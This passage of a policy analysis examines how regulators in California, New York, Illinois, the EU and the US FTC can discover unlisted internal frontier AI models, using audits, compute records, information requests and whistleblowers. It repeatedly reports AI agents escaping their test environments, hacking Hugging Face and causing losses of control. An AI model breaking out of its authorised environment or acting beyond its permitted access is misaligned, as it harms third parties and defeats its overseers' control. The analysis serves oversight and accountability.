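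Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in New York's RAISE Act, so employees there would have to rely on general employment law. Illinois copies much of California's whistleblower scheme, but not its rules on the burden of proof and temporary relief. It also lets employees report directly to its emergency management agency, which receives developers' filings.

Employees are also a less reliable source when few of them know about a model. If each person with access had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report would be about 84 per cent for R-4, which has 180 users, but only 11 per cent for a model with 12 users. The real chances are unknown and certainly not independent, because colleagues talk to each other. A company can also trace a leak more easily in a small team, which may further discourage its members from reporting. The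 research model in the Hugging Face attack had few users.

### Journalists and lawsuits

Reporters can publish what they learn without first establishing that a law covers the model. They can also get useful statements from developers, as Fortune did in its interview with Brockman. SB 53 bans developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk in any setting, so a false answer to a journalist about that risk can have legal consequences.

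Reporters can't compel an answer or inspect a company's computers, and they write mostly about companies their readers know. So press reports are best for pointing officials to systems at companies already on the register.

Lawsuits may produce more documents, but they tend to begin late. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its testing of advanced models. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither that article nor CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* mentions a claim under SB 53, which is consistent with how poorly the attack fits that law's definitions.

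Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That figure is so far one side's claim in a lawsuit, but if he can support it, the incidents may help officials identify other models. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it had shared information with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

### Independent audits

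Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a large frontier developer must have one every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, to give the AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Neither California's nor New York's law kept its audit requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

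Illinois will also have a register from January 2027. It will work much like New York's, except that developers must renew their statements every year. Developers will not have to list their models in it either, so the audit is more likely than the register to reveal an internal model.

The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer may require the auditor to read material on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking.

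The Act's text limits the audit to section 10, though Skadden describes the audit as covering compliance with the Act's obligations. Section 10 covers the safety framework, the reports on released models, the summaries of internal-use risk and the ban on false statements, but not the duties to register and to report incidents. An auditor might therefore examine how a company plans to respond to incidents without checking whether it reported every incident to the state.

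Section 10 still gives the auditor a good reason to ask for a list of models. A developer must follow its framework for its frontier models, including when it manages the risks of internal use. The auditor can't judge whether the developer did so for every model without knowing which models it has. A careful auditor would follow the accountants' method by starting from the computer logs, picking the largest training jobs of the year, and asking what happened to the model each one produced. An auditor who started from the developer's own risk assessments would see only the models the developer had chosen to assess.

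The Act doesn't require the auditor to include an inventory in the report. The report must describe the company's internal controls, the audit's methods, the nature of the information reviewed and any material departures from section 10, so an unassessed model might appear as a departure. However, the state receives a redacted copy, and even on request it is entitled only to the report "with redactions". The developer may redact trade secrets, and it could claim that the existence of an unreleased model is one. The officials who needed to ask about R-5 might then not know it existed, even if the auditor did.

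Illinois could fix this by requiring the auditor to tell the state, in confidence, how many frontier models it found and whether each one appeared in the company's summaries. The Act already exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so the legislature seems to have expected officials to hold such material.

The terms of an outside review can also exclude relevant events. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to analyse the Hugging Face incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they produced 91 pages but that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The signs in late May and the alert in June fell outside those dates, so a regulator could learn little from even an excellent analysis about which models OpenAI was using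 in the spring.

New York has instead set up a centre at Binghamton University, with 55 million dollars in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers. The centre could give DIGIT expertise that a new office lacks. But frameworks describe procedures and need not list models, so reviewing them will not show whether a company has left a model out.

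### Evaluators who work inside the company

An annual auditor may arrive months after staff begin using a model. A resident evaluator, an outside expert who works at the company throughout the year, could notice the model within days. Kwon and Casper's comparison with nuclear inspectors suggests how this might work. Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois Act requires a resident evaluator.

A nuclear reactor is much easier to track than an AI model, which is a set of files that staff can copy to another computer. An evaluator who can see only the projects that managers choose to show would learn little more than an official reading the company's filing. To check for omissions, the evaluator would need permission to see every large training job and every model that staff can run, and to talk to employees without a manager present.

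If a confidentiality agreement lets the evaluator report only to the company's directors, the evaluator could find R-5 and the regulator's list would still omit it. A law could require the evaluator to tell the authority about any unlisted model above the threshold while keeping other findings confidential. Without such a rule, a company that pays the evaluator or can end the arrangement may also influence how hard the evaluator looks.

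### Cloud and chip records

Chip sellers know how many chips they have delivered to a developer, cloud providers bill customers for the time they use, and electricity suppliers meter the power. In the Cambridge dissertation *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) argues that the most capable models are hard to hide because of the hardware they need. Most leading developers train them in their own huge data centres or rent space from a few highly visible providers.

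These records are most valuable for finding developers that nobody has thought to ask. The hypothetical $139 million training run used about 69 million chip-hours, and a cloud provider could search its invoices for every customer that used that much in a year. The search might find the trading firm and the lean laboratory that other tests miss, but it would also find customers that used the chips for weather forecasting or running finished models.

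Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois Act requires cloud providers or chip sellers to report anything. The Commerce Department's abandoned rule would have covered the owners of very large clusters, but it would not have required them to report who was renting the clusters.

Officials can also use a cluster's size to estimate how much training it could support. Suppose a company has 200,000 chips, each with a maximum of 10^15 FLOP a second, and gets useful work from 40 per cent of that capacity:

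200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^19 FLOP a second

10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^19) = 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days

Over 90 days the cluster could perform about 6.2 × 10^26 operations, enough to reach the American threshold six times. If the company has declared only one new model that quarter, an official may wonder how it used the rest of the cluster's capacity. Suppose the company answers as follows.

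| Invented use over 90 days | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the declared model | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Answering customers' requests | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| Experiments and failed training runs | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Unexplained | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Estimated total | 6.2 × 10^26 |

The unexplained compute would be more than enough to train another frontier model, but the total depends on the official's assumption of 40 per cent. If the company got 30 per cent, the cluster performed about 4.7 × 10^26 operations, and the unexplained amount falls to about 0.1 × 10^26. An error of ten percentage points could therefore make it look as if a whole model were missing. Real use may well be lower than the official assumed, because chips break down, wait for data or stand idle between jobs.

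The gap therefore justifies asking questions, but it is poor evidence for a fine. The official could ask for the logs of the ten largest jobs and the name of the model that each one trained. If one of those models is missing from the company's filing, that is much more specific evidence than spare capacity.

A balanced account doesn't prove that the list is complete either. The company could have recorded the training of R-5 under "experiments", perhaps honestly, if its researchers still thought of the model that way. It could also have trained R-5 in an earlier quarter or in a data centre that the official doesn't know about. The calculation also can't show what a model can do or which staff are using it.

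### Models that need less compute

Checks on computing power will work less well if developers can train dangerous models with little of it. Kembery's dissertation raises the general concern that models may become easier to train without detection. It describes five overlapping developments that could make AI less visible to regulators: small models, hidden models, models that people improve after training, decentralised training, and models with published weights.

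OpenAI was a famous company with enormous computing resources, and outsiders did not know about its research model mainly because the company had no reason to announce it. A regulator could have learned about the model by sending OpenAI a routine letter, but finding an unknown developer takes a different kind of evidence.

Kembery cites a 2024 estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. At the central rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about 28 months; across the range, this takes about 18 to 43 months. After a tenfold fall, a model that needs 14.5 days on the hypothetical cluster today would need about a day and a half. Kembery warns that progress could reach a ceiling.

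If roughly this rate continues, officials will find it increasingly hard to tell an important training run from an ordinary experiment by looking at a cluster's quarterly total. The size of the run matters much less to an employee or a resident evaluator, who may know about a model because people in the company are using it.

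## Demanding information once a system is known

An official who has learned a model's name from a filing, an accident or an employee can ask the developer for records about it. What the developer must hand over depends on how the power is worded and how precisely the official can describe the missing information. The European Commission began to use such powers in August 2026. By November it was asking two of the best-known developers how many incidents they had experienced and which models were involved.

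### What Article 91 lets the Commission ask

The European Commission's *Article 91*, an online edition of the provision that includes the amendments of July 2026, lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model for:

- the documents the provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55;
- any additional information necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the AI Act.

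Article 53 applies to providers in general and deals with technical documentation, copyright and the public summary of training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, including incident reports.

A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request. The provider must supply the information and remains responsible if its lawyers answer wrongly on its behalf.

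The Commission can send a request only to a provider, so it has to know of at least one model that makes the company a provider. A trading firm that has used its model only internally could reply that it has placed nothing on the market and does not have to answer. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models in the EU, so they can make that argument only about particular internal models.

The Commission has a good argument that it may ask about an internal model even before anyone has settled whether the Act covers that model. Article 91 extends to information needed to assess compliance with the whole Act, including the duty in Article 52 to notify large models. To check whether a provider has notified every model it should have, the Commission needs to know which large models the provider left out and why. A provider could object that a model outside the Act has no bearing on compliance with it, which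 would bring back the circularity problem, and a court might have to decide.

The Commission may also request information from a provider when the scientific panel asks it to and needs the information for its own tasks. The Commission says these tasks include issuing alerts about systemic risks and advising on how to classify models, so they go beyond checking one company's compliance. The 60-member panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss of control, the monitoring of models and recursive self-improvement. A question about an internal research agent would fit all three subjects. The request would still have to be necessary and proportionate, and it could go only to a provider.

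### Access to the model itself

Documents may not show what a model can do. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself, after consulting the board that represents the member states. It may do this either to assess compliance, when the answers to an Article 91 request are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from a model in the Act's top class. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

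Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission adopts a decision that specifies the access it wants and the time limit. That access may include the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model and the ability to change the system's state while it runs. It may also include every level of access that the company's own employees have. Employee-level access matters most for internal systems, because evaluators could use it to test the helpful-only version instead of the public one. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do where the integrity of the evaluation requires it.

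The decision has to concern a particular model. If the Commission obtained access to R-4, the invented model in the earlier filing, its evaluators would have no right to search for the unlisted R-5, though they might notice it by chance on the same computers.

An evaluation also takes longer to arrange than a letter takes to send, so the developer may have overwritten the relevant version before the evaluators arrive. Neither article lets the Commission order a developer to keep a copy. The Commission can order interim measures, but only when there is an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence of an infringement. A legal duty to keep tested versions could also cover any version named in a request.

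### Fines for silence and for incomplete answers

*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with an Article 91 request, gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

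A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 3 per cent of that, or 600 million euros. For a laboratory with a turnover of 40 million euros, 3 per cent is only 1.2 million, so the 15 million maximum applies instead. A developer with few sales could therefore still face a large fine, although any fine must be proportionate.

The penalty for incomplete answers could be especially useful for the regulator's list of systems. Suppose the company that owns R-5 never notified the Commission about it. To fine the company for the missing notice, the Commission would have to prove that the Act required one, which could mean years of argument about internal use. If the company had also left R-5 out of a list that the Commission was entitled to request, the Commission could fine it for the incomplete list without settling that argument.

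The Commission also has time to discover the omission, because it normally has five years from the violation to impose a fine. Each further request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, not counting time in court. If the company sent an incomplete list in January 2027, a further request in January 2030 would give the Commission until January 2035. The company might therefore still face a fine if a former employee came forward long after leaving.

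### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office had spent the previous year in informal talks with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers if the talks are not enough.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the first formal requests on 26 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed that developers of some of the most advanced models had received them but did not name the companies. The requests covered:

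- how developers protect their models, physically and digitally, against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) draws on Virkkunen's October remarks to the scientific panel and adds that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

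The AI Office sent separate requests about copyright and training data to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received these requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) and Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* attribute the same figure to the Commission, but for these requests and the security requests combined. It is therefore unclear whether the figure includes the security requests.

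The AI Office could choose many of the recipients of the copyright requests by looking for companies that sell a model but have not published a summary, which anyone can check. Officials can't find internal models this way, because a company that keeps its model to itself has no public page from which a summary could be missing.

### The date and legal force of the August requests

Accounts differ on when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because Borak reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests. That confirmation is consistent with Mätzler's date, but it shows only that the letters had gone out by 26 August. Boursorama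 mentions that Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain the confusion.

It is less clear whether companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company need not answer a simple request about certain AI *systems* under the AI Office's supervision, although the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. The Office can also make a more formal request by decision. For *models*, Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding.

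The wording of the Act supports what Mondaq says about models. Article 91 requires the provider to supply the information and does not divide requests into two types, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to supply it. Agence Europe quotes Virkkunen as saying that requests for information would become "mandatory" in August. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* likewise distinguishes the informal contacts before 2 August from the power to compel afterwards.

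Euractiv describes a two-step procedure. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a new request, and only then does the company risk a fine for silence. Article 91 also requires the letter to warn of fines for bad answers but does not mention fines for giving none. Most likely, companies had a legal duty to answer, and the Commission intended to send a second letter before fining anyone for silence. Its public statements do not show whether it could have fined companies for ignoring the August letters alone.

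The question had little practical effect because the companies replied. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* quotes Virkkunen as saying in November that the Commission had received answers from all the companies and was analysing them.

### The November questions

Until October, the Commission had not named any recipients of its requests for information, according to the Swiss financial site cash.ch. Euronews then identified OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of that report, both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient. Boursorama describes requests for information as a step before any formal inquiry, although news accounts called this an investigation.

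ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that the AI Office sent the two companies further questions on Friday 6 November. Virkkunen revealed this to four journalists in Lisbon, and said that opening an investigation was also possible. From her account in the two Portuguese newspapers, the Commission wanted to know:

- how many incidents had occurred;
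- which incidents had occurred in Europe;
- which models had caused them;
- how the companies had corrected their practices afterwards.

Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

The Commission still had to ask the two companies for a basic count, even though it already had their public models, voluntary documents, incident reports and replies to a formal request. This may be partly because the August questions, as Virkkunen described them, concerned procedures. A company could explain in detail how it protects, tests and monitors its models without listing any incidents or naming an internal model.

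The question about Europe helps to decide whether the Act applies, at least under the test that a Commission official gave Euronews. To use that test, the Commission must know which escapes affected the EU market, and the companies hold most of the records that would show this. This is a small example of Kwon and Casper's circle. The Commission can partly avoid the problem because it asked for the total number of incidents as well as the number in Europe. If a company reported twelve incidents and said that two had affected Europe, officials could at least ask how it had classified the other ten.

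The question about models will add only those involved in incidents to the regulator's list. If R-4 was involved in two incidents and R-5 in none, even a complete and honest answer would leave the AI Office unaware of R-5.

The count depends on what a company considers an incident. One company might count any escape to the open internet, such as OpenAI's in late May, while another might count only break-ins that caused damage. Unless the November letters define "incident", their totals will not be comparable.

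Punto Informatico reports that in October Virkkunen mentioned losses of control at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent model evaluators. The further questions she described in November went only to OpenAI and Anthropic. If an independent evaluator is not a provider of any model, the Commission could not use Article 91 to question it and would have to ask the developer whose model it was testing.

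### A power over companies instead of models

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order companies to file reports, or to answer specific questions in writing, about their organisation, business, conduct, practices and management. The power does not depend on a class of model, and it applies to most companies whose business affects commerce, with exceptions such as banks. The FTC does not have to suspect a violation first.

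A developer that received such an order could not refuse on the ground that a model was unreleased, fell below a compute threshold or was used only for research. The FTC could ask the developer to list every large model it had trained, and the agency's 2026 inquiry into AI laboratories would be an obvious opportunity to do so.

| | Article 91 of the AI Act | Article 92 of the AI Act | Section 6(b) of the FTC Act |
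|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority must identify | A provider of a general-purpose model | A particular model | A company |
| What it can obtain | Documents and answers needed to assess compliance | Access to the model, including code and weights | Written reports and answers about the business |
| Whether it can ask a cloud company about its customers | Generally no | No | Yes |
| Consequence of refusal | Fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or 15 million euros | The same | A daily penalty, and possibly a court order |

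Section 6(b) therefore removes the legal part of the circularity problem, but the FTC may still lack the evidence it needs to know which company to ask.

The FTC could reduce that shortage by writing to suppliers. Because a cloud company's business also affects commerce, the FTC could order it to search its invoices for customers that had used enough chip-hours to train a frontier model. Under Article 91, the Commission could not ask this of a cloud company that provides no model of its own, and one that does could object that its customers' usage has nothing to do with its own compliance.

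Two features of American law limit the power. First, an agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more companies normally needs approval from the White House budget office under the Paperwork Reduction Act. It could write to the nine largest cloud companies without this approval, but would normally need it to survey every possible developer. Second, the daily penalty is small, and it begins only after a company has ignored a notice of default for 30 days. Congress originally set the penalty at 100 dollars a day, and inflation adjustments have raised it to several hundred. At 700 dollars a day, a company would owe about 256,000 dollars for a year of penalties. A court order is a more serious threat because a company that defies one can be held in contempt.

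### Drafting a request for a list

An official who has no detailed filing can first ask for a list, then use it to write a precise demand for documents. The questions below are an invented example under Article 91, each paired with the duty it would help the Commission check.

| Question | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Name every model you have trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, released or not, and give its training compute. List copies in regular use under the original. | To check notifications under Article 52 |
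| For each model, state who uses it, for what work and since when. If you did not notify the Commission, explain why. | To check whether the Act covers the model |
| List each occasion since 2 August 2025 when a model gained access to a computer outside the environment you had authorised. Give the date, the model and the country. | To check incident reports under Article 55 |
| State which records you searched to answer, for which dates, and which relevant records you did not search. | To check whether the answers are complete |

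The third question describes an event instead of using the word "incident", so a company can't leave out a case on the grounds that it caused no damage. Answers to the first two questions would reveal R-5 even if it had never left its test environment.

Suppose the Commission sends this request on 11 January 2027 and gives the company two weeks to answer the first two questions. The company lists R-5 on 25 January and says it did not notify the Commission because only its researchers use the model. On 1 February the Commission could ask for R-5's compute calculation, its latest hacking test and the rules that let it start training runs. The company could still argue about the Act's scope, but it could no longer say the request was too vague to answer. If the documents left doubts about what R-5 could do, the Commission would have grounds to seek access under Article 92.

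### Breadth and cost

Companies can object that asking for an inventory of internal models is a search for violations without evidence of any. The objection would be strong against a request for every experiment, but the compute threshold keeps the list short. A developer with three original models and five variants of each would list 18 entries. Stating a purpose for each question also helps, because Article 91 limits additional information to what is necessary for assessing compliance. The first letter should not ask for details that aren't needed to establish that a model exists, such as the design of a new training method.

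The amount of work for a company depends mostly on the question about past events. Mätzler remarks that the August request was not as simple as its title suggested. Suppose a company has 140,000 records of tests, about as many as Anthropic reviewed after the Hugging Face attack. If software flags 1 per cent of them and an employee spends half an hour on each, that step alone takes 700 hours, about twice what the Commerce Department expected each company to spend in a year on its abandoned reporting rule. There could be far more records if the question also covered everyday use.

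The Commission can spread this work out by setting a short deadline for listing the models and events the company already knows about, and a longer one for searching old records. Under the implementing regulation, a provider can also request an extension before a deadline expires, if it gives good reasons and the delay would not harm the investigation.

### Companies that do not know what their agents have done

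A company may honestly report no break-ins because it has searched and found none, or because, like Anthropic before its review, it has not yet looked. This is the best reason to ask which records a company searched. "None, after searching every test since August 2025" is a much more useful answer than "none", and easier to prove false.

A company might reasonably fear a fine for failing to mention something it did not know, because Article 101 covers negligent omissions as well as intentional ones. That fear could lead its lawyers to give answers so cautious that officials learn little from them. The request can reduce this risk by letting the company say what it has not searched. Officials can then treat an admitted gap differently from a confident answer that nobody checked. Article 91 does not expressly require a company to correct its answer when new facts emerge, so the Commission would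 need to repeat the question, perhaps every quarter.

If officials also want to check the company's records themselves, a random sample would be a poor way to find rare events. If three of the 140,000 tests contained a break-in and officials examined 1,000 at random, they would have only about a 2 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the three. They would do better to ask the company for every test in which a model connected to an address outside its permitted network. A model can't break into another organisation's computers over the internet without making such a connection, so this search should find all three cases if the company has kept complete network records.
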